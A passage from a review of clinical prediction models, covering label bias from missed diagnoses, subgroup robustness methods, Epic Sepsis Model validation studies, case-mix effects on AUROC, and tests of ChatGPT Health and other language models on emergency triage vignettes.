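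Hospitals differ in when and how often they record patients' measurements. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, trained models on 7,762 intensive-care patients from one institution. Adding trends in the patients' measurements to the latest values raised the AUROC from 0.849 to 0.870 at that institution and from 0.790 to 0.819 at 204 other hospitals. Adding the timing and frequency of measurements raised it further at the original institution, to 0.876, but left it almost unchanged at the other hospitals, at 0.818. The timing data did help when Pike trained the models on records from many hospitals, even when he tested them at the original institution. The models trained at one institution probably learned recording habits specific to it.

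Models can also do worse when they ignore these habits. In *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) trained models on patients admitted to intensive care on weekdays and tested them on weekend admissions. Models that ignored which laboratory tests staff had ordered, and when, did worse on the weekend admissions than a model that included both. Neither study reported results for atypical patients, so the argument that shortcuts harm them in particular still rests mostly on reasoning.

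### Missed diagnoses become training labels

If many patients like the woman with nausea are labeled low-risk in the training data because nobody recorded their heart attacks, the model learns from those labels that nausea is harmless.

Let p(x) now stand for the true risk of disease in patients with record x, and d(x) for the probability that the hospital diagnoses the disease in those who have it. If there are no false diagnoses, a model with unlimited records learns:

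learned risk = p(x) × d(x)

Suppose 10% of patients with chest pain are having a heart attack, and the hospital diagnoses 98% of those attacks. Among patients with nausea, 2% are having one, and the hospital diagnoses 60%. A model trained on the hospital's records will learn risks of 9.8% and 1.2%. It understates the first risk by a fiftieth and the second by two fifths, and more records from the same hospital would not correct either figure. The model would also look perfectly calibrated when tested against those records. If staff then trust its low scores for patients with nausea, they may catch fewer of these patients' heart attacks, and the next model will learn an even lower risk.

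A hospital could test whether incorrect labels are causing these errors by linking its visits to death records and to later visits at any hospital, correcting the labels, and retraining the model. If the retrained model makes fewer errors, the incorrect labels caused the difference.

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, studied a closely related problem, in which untested patients are missing from the training data instead of appearing in it as healthy. They trained three models on emergency patients who had undergone cardiac catheterization, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries, to predict from the electrocardiogram (ECG) alone who would then need a stent or bypass. Among catheterized patients, the AUROC was 0.740 to 0.770. In 65,854 visits where patients had neither catheterization nor a stress test, the models' AUROC for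 major cardiovascular events over the next 30 days was 0.381 to 0.478, worse than random guessing.

An example with invented numbers shows how a model trained only on catheterized patients can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose that 5% of patients have a heart condition that doesn't show on the ECG. Their symptoms or blood tests worry doctors, who catheterize 90% of them. Of everyone else, doctors catheterize 70% of those with an abnormal ECG but only 5% of those with a normal one. Among the catheterized patients, about 6% of those with an abnormal ECG and 49% of those with a normal one will have the hidden condition. Even if patients with an abnormal ECG also have a 30% risk of a condition that does show on the ECG, the model will rank a normal ECG as more dangerous. Among the patients whom doctors didn't catheterize, the hidden condition is rare and those with an abnormal ECG are at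 higher risk.

The real data fit this account. Schubert and colleagues also trained separate models on different heart conditions, using records from a hospital in Chongqing, and applied them to the untested patients. The model for heart attacks with a fully or nearly blocked artery, which often shows on the ECG, had an AUROC of 0.709. The model for unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, had an AUROC of 0.310. For the angina model, the rate of major events was 34.3% in the tenth of patients it scored lowest and 5.7% in the tenth it scored highest.

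Those events are only a proxy for missed disease. Doctors may have judged some patients too frail for catheterization, and those patients would have many events even if no diagnosis was missed. The dataset excludes some such patients, but perhaps not all.

### Textbook cases in language models

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word in a very large collection of text. Its training also minimizes an average loss, so rare kinds of passages have little weight, as rare groups of patients do when a model is trained on patient data. If most descriptions of heart attacks mention chest pain, for example, those that don't will have little effect on what the model learns.

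The reasoning is sound, but the premise that atypical presentations are rare in the training data is mostly conjecture. Textbooks tend to describe the classic presentation first, but doctors publish case reports because a case is unusual, so atypical presentations could be more common in medical text than among actual patients. Developers of commercial models seldom release their training text, so outsiders can't count how often these presentations appear.

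The general idea that models do worse on descriptions unlike those they learned from has more support. Butler and colleagues cite work in which models trained on Western medical data failed to adapt to local dialects and cultural descriptions of symptoms in low- and middle-income countries. Those failures involved unfamiliar language, but a patient can describe an atypical heart attack in ordinary words.

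A convincing test would use a model whose training text is public. Researchers could count how often the text describes each disease with and without its usual signs, and check whether the model makes more errors on the presentations described less often. They could also train the model further on descriptions of atypical cases and test it on new ones. They would need to know how often each presentation occurs in real patients, because a model should consider a heart attack less likely without chest pain, but it may lower its estimate too far.

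### Are these patients hard for everyone?

If three of 100 women with nausea, fatigue and a pulse of 88 are having heart attacks, and nothing in the triage record separates them from the other 97, the best possible estimate of heart attack risk is 3% for each of the 100. A model that gives this estimate and alerts at 5% will miss all three. Its error rate for heart attacks of this kind is 100%, even though its estimates are as accurate as the triage record allows.

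This kind of uncertainty is called irreducible because no amount of training data will remove it, but it does depend on the inputs. An ECG or a troponin test might pick out the three women at once, so a case that is impossible to identify at triage may be easy an hour later.

Researchers can distinguish irreducible uncertainty from a lack of data by adding records from the group and checking whether its error falls. The figures below are invented. Both columns follow a common pattern in which error equals a fixed floor plus a part that shrinks with the square root of the number of records.

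| Training records from the group | Error if data are lacking | Error if signs overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 30% |
| 400 | 16% | 24% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 19% |

The two situations look identical at 100 records. If error falls as records are added, that is good evidence that data were lacking. A flat error curve is ambiguous because the signs may overlap, the labels may contain the same missed diagnoses, the model may be too rigid to use the new records, or the records may come from a hospital with different patients.

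In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained image and text models on a fixed amount of data while varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. A model reading chest X-rays did equally well on older patients whether or not it had trained on any. A model classifying skin lesions was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its training data had included none of them. Neither a group's scarcity in the original training data nor the model's initial performance on it reliably predicted whether the group would benefit from a larger share. Groups gained more when the model's internal representation already separated them from other patients.

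Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, started with training data from 1,000 intensive-care patients at one hospital, then added either more patients from that hospital or up to 1,000 from another. Increasing an ethnic group's share of the data did not reliably raise accuracy for that group. At one hospital, adding patients from any source improved overall accuracy but worsened it for patients recorded as "Other". The researchers tested each model on only 400 patients, so results for small groups are likely to be noisy. Accuracy was lowest in groups where the model's average prediction was furthest from the true rate, which suggests that differences in how common the outcome was contributed to the errors.

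Both studies are evidence against the simple explanation that a model fails on a group because it has too few examples of that group. They don't settle whether this explains errors in atypical patients, because older people and people in different ethnic groups mostly have ordinary presentations of their diseases.

### What retraining has achieved

If errors concentrate in atypical patients because training minimizes average loss, changing that objective should help. Reweighting gives more weight in the average to patients who are rare or for whom the model performs poorly. Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) instead minimizes the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. In the earlier example, it would favor model 2, however rare the atypical patients were.

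*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared many such methods. Three of its datasets were medical: an international registry of heart attacks and related conditions, intensive-care records, and chest X-rays. The groups were demographic, such as older women. The table gives accuracy in the worst group, then average accuracy, when the methods had no information about the groups. Just Train Twice retrains a model with extra copies of the cases it got wrong. MARLA, the paper's own method, corrects the model only along the directions in its internal representation where errors concentrate.

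| | Heart registry | Intensive care | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.3% / 95.1% | 72.1% / 80.0% | 41.7% / 88.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 67.2% / 74.7% | 72.1% / 79.2% | 60.4% / 75.2% |
| MARLA | 94.2% / 95.8% | 78.2% / 81.0% | 75.3% / 79.6% |

The X-ray results fit the average-loss explanation because the images contained useful information about the worst group that ordinary training had not used. Group DRO also helped on the X-rays, reaching 69.6% in the worst group when given only the patients' race. But average accuracy fell by about 9 points with MARLA, so some of the gain may come from trading one kind of error for another.

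In the heart registry, models trained the ordinary way performed nearly as well on the worst group as on average, and many of the alternative training methods did worse. This is weak evidence about patients like the woman with nausea, whom a hospital sent home, because the registry includes only patients admitted with a recognized condition.

Group DRO also needs someone to specify the groups. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that protecting the known groups can leave an omitted one worse off than ordinary training would. Patients who have a heart attack without chest pain are hard to specify as a group because a hospital knows who they are only after diagnosis. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026), which had five training scans from women with one type of lung cancer, warns that Group DRO can also overfit very small groups or put all its weight on one of them.

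If distribution shift causes these errors, retraining on local data should help, and some evidence suggests it does. When Pike removed half or more of the measurements from patients' records, the timing data stopped being useful, but retraining under the same conditions made it useful again. Tan and colleagues got their best results by combining extra data with recalibration.

None of this repairs missing or misleading labels. Schubert and colleagues calculated the risks exactly in their simulation, as if the model had unlimited data, and the ranking still reversed. Reweighting the tested patients using the model's inputs did not prevent the reversal. Only reweighting with the true probabilities of testing did, and those depended on information the model didn't have.

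Methods that look for a model's mistakes can make the model worse when labels are wrong, and Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is vulnerable to noisy labels. Suppose a model correctly gives the woman with nausea a high risk score, but she is labeled "well" in her record. The method treats the score as an error, gives her case extra weight and trains the model to lower her score.

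## What have hospitals found with models that predict sepsis and deterioration?

The most closely studied of these models is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the electronic health records company Epic Systems. It reads each patient's record every 15 minutes and gives a score from 0 to 100. More than half of American hospitals use it, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. It scores so many complex patients that, if errors cluster among them, the pattern should be visible in its results.

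Several research teams suspect that the errors of models that predict sepsis and deterioration cluster in complex and atypical patients. But most of their evidence comes from comparing hospitals, and a model can look worse at a hospital with sicker patients without making any new kind of mistake.

### The first version

Epic released version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, a formula that added up weighted facts from the patient's record. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

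*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospitalizations with sepsis (67%). It still raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations, of which only about 12% involved sepsis. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group an alert could have helped most.

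Epic disputed the result and said that a higher threshold would suit physicians and nurses. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even more patients. Epic and the Michigan researchers also counted sepsis cases differently. Epic used billing codes. One of the researchers called these codes imprecise in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, but added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong.

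The Michigan figures covered all patients together. A later study, *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance* (2023), examined why results differed between hospitals, using more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. According to the University of Michigan's summary, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several health conditions and more patients with cancer. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be hard to distinguish from sicker patients' other signs and symptoms, and that such models may be most useful at hospitals where patients are less acutely ill.

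*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined figures from these nine hospitals with two other studies and reported a pooled AUROC of 0.65. Heterogeneity was 99.7%, which means that chance explains almost none of the variation between results. With more than 900,000 patients, though, chance differences become so small that even modest real differences can produce a figure this high.

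The explanation is much less certain. A hospital that treats a lot of cancer probably also has many patients with several conditions and a lot of sepsis, and nine hospitals are too few to separate the effects of the three. Comparing hospitals also doesn't show which patients the model missed. If laboratory results arrived late for everyone at a big cancer center, for example, the model would do badly there even if it were just as accurate for patients with cancer as for those without.

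### The second version

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can fine-tune it on its own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. The sites were large referral centers at Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University, academic and community hospitals at Emory, and a MetroHealth hospital that serves many poor patients.

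| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
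| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Version 2 performed better than version 1 at every site. AUROC was lower at the two referral centers, which had more sepsis, but the lowest AUROC was in Michigan, while Oregon had the most sepsis.

A hospital that copies another hospital's score threshold can miss sepsis cases. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its sepsis cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37.

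The last row of the table matters most in emergency care. Version 2's scores are unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Epic recommends discarding them. The researchers therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. If we count these patients as missed, the threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

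The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff ordered a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics, so the excluded patients got treatment without the model's help. But, as with the missed heart attacks, the study counted anyone whose sepsis nobody suspected as not having it, and counted a low score for that person as a success.

Wong, Currey and colleagues also compared the model's performance across groups defined by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Performance closely followed how common sepsis was in each group, and no group stood out otherwise. These groups don't separate patients by medical complexity, so a 50-year-old transplant recipient is counted with a healthy 50-year-old.

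The researchers write in their discussion that sepsis that begins in the hospital is more complex and harder to predict than sepsis that begins at home, and that the results at the referral centers support earlier evidence that patient complexity affects these models. However, the article gives no results by comorbidity (coexisting illness). The figures under the "illness complexity" heading in its patient table are length of stay and mortality, which don't show how well the model did in complex patients.

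### How AUROC can fall without any new errors

Because of the case-mix effect, AUROC depends on the patients as well as the model. If the patients are all at similar risk, even a perfect estimate of that risk will poorly separate those who deteriorate from those who don't.

Suppose a model correctly estimates every patient's risk of sepsis, which is always 1%, 10% or 40%. Two hospitals each use it on 1,000 patients, and the alert fires at 40%.

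| | Community hospital | Referral hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 1% risk | 800 | 100 |
| Patients at 10% risk | 100 | 500 |
| Patients at 40% risk | 100 | 400 |
| Patients with sepsis | 58 | 211 |
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Sensitivity | 69% | 76% |
| Specificity | 94% | 70% |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 40% |

These AUROCs count ties as half. At the community hospital, 792 of the 942 patients without sepsis are at 1% risk, so most of the comparisons are easy, while only 99 of 789 are at that risk at the referral hospital. The AUROC is therefore much lower at the referral hospital, even though every score is correct at both hospitals and the alert catches a larger share of sepsis cases at the referral hospital.

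Now suppose that the model does fail on some complex patients. Half of the referral hospital's 400 patients at 40% risk take drugs that suppress fever, and the model gives those 200 a score of 10%. AUROC drops again, to 0.65, and sensitivity drops to 38%. Someone who saw only the AUROC could not tell whether the model was failing or the patients were more alike. Checking calibration would reveal the problem, because 40% of the patients on these drugs have sepsis and the model predicted 10%.

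To settle the matter, a hospital needs to measure both calibration and sensitivity within groups it defines in advance by complexity, such as patients with none, one or two, or three or more chronic conditions. Sensitivity can differ between groups even when the model scores everyone correctly, as it does in the table. A perfectly calibrated model can still miss every case in a group whose risk never reaches the threshold, as with the women whose triage records all indicated a 3% risk.

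Length of stay can also distort the comparison. Researchers often judge a whole stay by its highest score, which gives patients who stay longer more chances of a false alarm. The median patient got 93 scores at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth. If every score had an independent 1% chance of causing a false alarm, 61% of patients with 93 scores would have at least one, compared with 10% of those with 11. Scores taken 15 minutes apart are far from independent, so the real effect is smaller.

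It also cannot explain the whole gap. When Wong, Currey and colleagues judged each score separately, by whether sepsis followed within 12 hours, AUROC was still lowest at Michigan (0.75) and highest at MetroHealth (0.85).

But the evaluation method can change how accurate a model appears. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, used both methods on 31,951 hospitalizations at three Boston-area hospitals. Version 2, without local fine-tuning, had an AUROC of 0.86 when they evaluated whole stays and 0.62 when they evaluated the scores hour by hour. AUROC fell to 0.53 when they also silenced the alert for eight hours each time it fired, as many hospitals do. They think patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early false alarm, which then silences the alert when it would be useful.

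### Results within groups of patients

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained version 2 silently at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the northeastern United States. The case-mix effect appeared across their 198,494 encounters. AUROC was 0.95 in patients whom triage nurses rated "less urgent", 0.1% of whom had sepsis, and 0.74 in those who needed immediate care, 18.2% of whom did.

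The researchers attribute the pattern to what they call risk compression. Nearly all patients in intensive care have abnormal vital signs or failing organs, so their risks are similar and hard to rank. The AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

The overall AUROC of 0.89 was also raised much higher by including people who were well enough to go home. They made up about two thirds of the encounters, and almost none had sepsis. Among patients admitted to the hospital, AUROC was only 0.75. A doctor who has already decided to admit a patient and wants to know if they have sepsis can expect performance closer to 0.75.

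The model's AUROC was 0.88 at the two academic hospitals and 0.90 at the community hospitals. Academic hospitals would be expected to treat more complex patients, so the small gap suggests that complexity did not greatly reduce the model's performance. The definition of sepsis made more difference, with an overall AUROC of 0.85 under one standard definition and 0.94 under another. Errors could still cluster in complex patients within a hospital, because the article reports calibration for the whole population and not by triage level or coexisting illness.

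Tuttle and colleagues did report sensitivity within strata, by age, with the alert firing at a score of 25.

| | Under 34 | 34 to 69 | Over 69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitalizations with sepsis | 54 | 445 | 550 |
| Share with sepsis | 0.7% | 2.7% | 7.0% |
| AUROC | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Sensitivity | 35.2% | 58.9% | 67.1% |
| Specificity | 99.2% | 91.1% | 67.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 22.9% | 15.6% | 13.7% |

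The model missed about two thirds of the sepsis cases in people under 34 and about a third of those in people over 69. Its AUROC was poor in the older patients, for whom the main problem was false alarms. The youngest group had only 54 cases, but the 95% confidence interval for the model's sensitivity in that group runs from about 24% to 49%, well below the 67% sensitivity in people over 69.

Older patients tend to have more coexisting illnesses, so this result counts against the idea that the model mostly misses sepsis in complex patients. It fits rather better with the idea that errors cluster where a disease is unexpected, since sepsis is rare in young people. But even a perfect model would produce some of the difference, because fewer people in a low-risk group reach any given score.

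Sepsis was ten times as common in the oldest group as in the youngest, but alerts had a lower positive predictive value in the oldest group. The score's calibration may therefore differ by age, with the same score indicating a higher risk in a young patient than in an old one, although longer stays among older patients could also have added false alarms.

The comparison by race shows the same pattern. AUROC was lower in white patients than in Black patients (0.84 against 0.89), but sensitivity was slightly higher (63% against 60%). A hospital that audited only AUROC would have concluded that the model performed worse for white patients, even though it detected a slightly larger share of their sepsis cases.

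SepsisFinder, a Swedish sepsis model, had a similar AUROC in most of the groups that *Predicting sepsis onset using a machine learned causal probabilistic network algorithm* examined, although it fell to 0.872 in patients who died. Average precision, which summarizes positive predictive value across thresholds, was 0.595 in stays of two days but only 0.021 for sepsis that began in the hospital. Average precision falls whenever the condition becomes rarer among the patients and hours that the model screens, so this drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model was worse at recognizing hospital-onset sepsis. The figures show that most alerts for hospital-onset sepsis would be false, but not how many cases the model would miss.

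There is almost no evidence for immunosuppressed patients. *Diagnostic potential of extended inflammation parameters for sepsis identification* tested a model based on blood measurements and found an AUROC of 0.918 in patients with immunosuppression and 0.943 in the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the study included only 12 immunosuppressed patients, so each missed case changes the sensitivity by at least eight percentage points, and the study could have overlooked a large difference. Sensitivity was also lower in patients with chronic kidney disease (83% against 90%) and in those on corticosteroids (82% against 90%), but these samples were also small.

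The clearest case of a model failing in one group comes from pediatric triage. *Geographical validation of the Smart Triage Model by age group* reports an AUROC of 0.81 in children under five and 0.63 in newborns. That gap alone could reflect case mix, but the calibration slope was also lower in newborns, at 0.42 compared with 0.78 in children under five. A slope of 1 means the predicted differences in risk match the real ones, and a slope below 1 means the model exaggerates them. At a slope of 0.42, if the model puts one newborn's odds of the outcome at ten times another's, the real ratio is only about 2.6.

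Case mix can't explain that result, because a model that gives everyone the correct risk has a calibration slope of 1 in any group. The signs the model relies on were less informative in newborns. The failure was also limited to a narrow age range, since AUROC was 0.83 in babies between one and two months old.

Tools without machine learning can have the same problem. *Triage in major incidents* tested the tools that rescuers use to sort casualties. Their sensitivity was 5.8% to 14.6% lower in older adults than in people aged 16 to 64, and a larger share of the older people they flagged were flagged wrongly. A model that did badly on the same patients might do so simply because the vital signs it was given are weak predictors for them.

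The next step is to report results by coexisting illness and by presentation, which few studies do. The three articles on version 2 give no figures for patients with several chronic conditions or for sepsis without a fever. Ashour and colleagues call for calibration within subgroups before hospitals adopt AI triage, but the subgroups they set out to examine were age, sex, race or ethnicity, language and socioeconomic status. Even complete results for these subgroups would not have shown how well the models work in complex or atypical patients.

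*Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups* argues that routine measurements may relate to sepsis differently in patients with different chronic diseases, and that a single model for everyone could hide these differences. *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes*, which examined the care of 590 patients rather than a model, linked a higher risk of death to more coexisting illness and to infections with no clear source in the emergency department. Patients with a fever were less likely to die, so if a sepsis model does miss more of the patients without one, its errors fall on a group at higher risk of death.

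### Sepsis alerts during COVID-19

A hospital's case mix can also change over time, as it did within weeks in spring 2020. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts from version 1 of Epic's model before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case.

| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the 24 hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
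| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many alerts, and the hospital turned them off in April 2020. The share of patients triggering alerts had risen partly because hospitals had canceled elective surgery, which left fewer of the healthier patients. But even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 daily alerts would have come from only 14% of the patients who remained. The additional 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker than before, or whose illness resembled sepsis in the model's data.

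Some of those alerts may well have been correct. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, found that 28.2% of hospitalized patients who tested positive for the virus at five Massachusetts hospitals had sepsis associated with it. A correct alert could still be unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis, which needs antibiotics.

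Wong, Cao and colleagues counted alerts but did not measure the model's accuracy. The mix of patients clearly changed (covariate shift), but the alert counts can't show whether patients with the same record also had a different risk of sepsis than before, or whether the model was missing a larger share of patients with bacterial sepsis.

Other measurements over time have found no decline. Dutta and colleagues detected no drift between March and August 2024. *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* evaluated another model on 6,027 encounters at seven hospitals, where high-risk coexisting illnesses were common. Its AUROC for sepsis was 0.82 in both 2018–2021 and 2022–2025, and its predictions of death and intensive care admission stayed as accurate or improved slightly. These results are some evidence against slow decline, but an average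 over several years would hardly show a few bad weeks like those of April 2020.

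## What have tests of language models on emergency cases found?

Researchers can test a language model on a case they write themselves, then change one detail and ask again. They can study a sepsis model only on the patients a hospital sees, few of whom will have any particular unusual presentation. In the best-known test of a language model on invented cases, a consumer chatbot failed to send patients to the emergency department in half of its responses to emergencies, though that figure comes from just two invented patients. When another team gave the same cases to six other models, the failure rate ranged from 17% to 50%, depending on how the models had to answer.

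### ChatGPT Health

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health guidance to the public, including advice on how soon to see a clinician. Two days later, researchers began the test described in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

The study used 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added objective findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. Each of these 60 vignettes had 16 variants, covering every combination of four factors: whether the patient was white or Black, was a man or a woman, relayed a misleading opinion about the illness, and faced an obstacle such as poor insurance. This produced 960 responses, each of which had to end with a letter from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

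Three physicians set the correct answers. They gave 30 of the vignettes a single correct level and allowed two adjacent levels for the other 30. The table covers the vignettes with a single correct level.

| Correct level | Vignettes | Correct | Undertriaged | Overtriaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 35.2% | Impossible | 64.8% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
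| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency department now | 4 | 48.4% | 51.6% | Impossible |

Undertriage rates can be compared only within a triage level. The rate over all 480 responses in the table was just 9.0%, partly because nobody can undertriage a patient who belongs at the lowest level. Including more cases of sore throat would have lowered the overall rate without any change in how the system handled emergencies.

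The researchers attribute the poor results at both ends of the scale to central-tendency bias, a pull toward the middle. They suggest, as one of the journal's reviewers had proposed, that very mild and very urgent cases may be underrepresented in the training data. Caution about missing information explains the results for the mildest cases better than this bias does. ChatGPT Health overtriaged 95% of those cases when it had only symptoms, but 34% when it also had objective findings. In the sore throat case, for example, it often recommended seeing a doctor to check for strep, but never did so when the patient already had a negative strep test.

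The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery). ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. A system that avoided the most urgent triage level would have undertriaged some of these cases.

### Two patients who did not look ill enough

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the 64 emergency responses in the main test came from only two scenarios. The supplement gives the number undertriaged in each.

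| | With objective findings | Symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Four textbook emergencies | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The asthma patient is 36, has been wheezing for 12 hours, and has had only partial relief from four uses of a rescue inhaler. In the version with objective findings, the patient can blow out air at only about 60% of their best rate and has slightly high carbon dioxide in their blood, a sign that their breathing may be starting to fail. ChatGPT Health's response mentioned the carbon dioxide but downplayed it because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

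The other patient is 23 and has type 1 diabetes. Diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic, has made them thirsty and slightly nauseous, but they are alert and can sip water. When ChatGPT Health undertriaged this patient, it typically named the disease correctly but advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It described the normal potassium and kidney results as reassuring. A test that scored only the diagnosis would have counted these answers as correct.

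Both patients are young and have one chronic condition each, so neither is complex. Their presentations are also typical, since wheezing is the usual sign of asthma and thirst is a usual sign of ketoacidosis. But the patients lack the usual signs of severity, and their illnesses are becoming dangerous faster than they appear to be. If these errors cluster, it is in patients with an evolving illness, whatever their age or number of conditions.

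The study contains a little evidence about complexity. In 12 of its scenarios, the physicians allowed either C (see a doctor within two days) or the more urgent D. One of these patients had chronic kidney disease and a dangerous level of potassium, and another had started a diuretic that lowered their sodium. ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the physicians allowed in only 0.5% of the 384 responses to these scenarios. But this standard was easy to meet because C counted as correct, and ChatGPT Health chose C 72.7% of the time.

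None of the scenarios was a heart attack without chest pain, so the study can't show how the system would have advised the woman with nausea.

### How many emergencies did the study test?

A reviewer of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* objected that only four of the 30 clear vignettes were emergencies. After the researchers revised the paper, the same reviewer added that these four covered only two conditions, and that the textbook cases made the system look better than the paper had first suggested.

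Across all six scenarios, ChatGPT Health undertriaged the case in 33 of 192 responses (17%). Both the 17% and the 52% depend on which emergencies the researchers chose to write, so neither is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general.

The reviewer also objected to treating the 16 variants as independent tests. If changing the patient's race or insurance hardly affects the answer, the 960 responses provide less information than 960 independent ones would. Adjusted for the design effect, the 64 emergency responses carry about as much information as six or seven independent ones.

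The comparison between evolving and textbook emergencies also has a weakness. The researchers ran the textbook cases on 27 January, more than two weeks after the others, and acknowledge that OpenAI may have changed the model in between.

Another reviewer doubted that vignettes written by clinicians resemble what consumers type. The researchers replied that the system was unlikely to do better with real users, because the vignettes were complete and well organized. That is plausible, but a chatbot can ask a real user questions, and the prompt in this test required it to choose a letter even if it would normally ask for more information.

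### The same cases with other models

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure in consumer health AI*, tested how much the evaluation format affected the results. They gave the original vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, twice each, and varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable in Australia.

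The table shows how often the models undertriaged the four emergency vignettes. The second and third columns of results are for versions that the researchers reworded as a patient might put them, without changing the facts. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also judged the triage level of each free-text answer. Where they disagreed, the table gives both counts.

| | Original prompt | Patient's wording, free-text answer | Patient's wording, one-letter answer |
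|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis with test results | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 12 | 9 or 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asthma with test results | 0 of 12 | 5 or 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| All four | 16.7% | 50.0% | 20.8% |

The 16.7% is not comparable with ChatGPT Health's 51.6% because the replication used only the variant with a white man, no misleading opinion and no obstacle to care. On that variant, ChatGPT Health undertriaged one of the four vignettes, or 25%.

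The free-text answers don't clearly confirm the original result, despite the 50% undertriage rate. Every answer that counted as undertriage was at level C, none lower. For the ketoacidosis case, the models typically wrote that this looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should check their glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't test. For the asthma case, they advised care within hours, at an urgent care clinic or an emergency department.

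The four-level scale has no level for advice to seek care today. Level D means now and level C means within 24 to 48 hours, so "today" had to count as one or the other. The judging models also had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore advice about what to do if the patient's condition changed. A physician who reviewed two of these answers considered them appropriate and safe, though two is a very small sample.

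Scoring may not explain the whole difference. The models wrote a new answer for each format, so they may really have recommended less urgent care in free text, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge. The two judging models graded some of their own answers, and they disagreed on 11.5% of the free-text answers to the rewritten cases.

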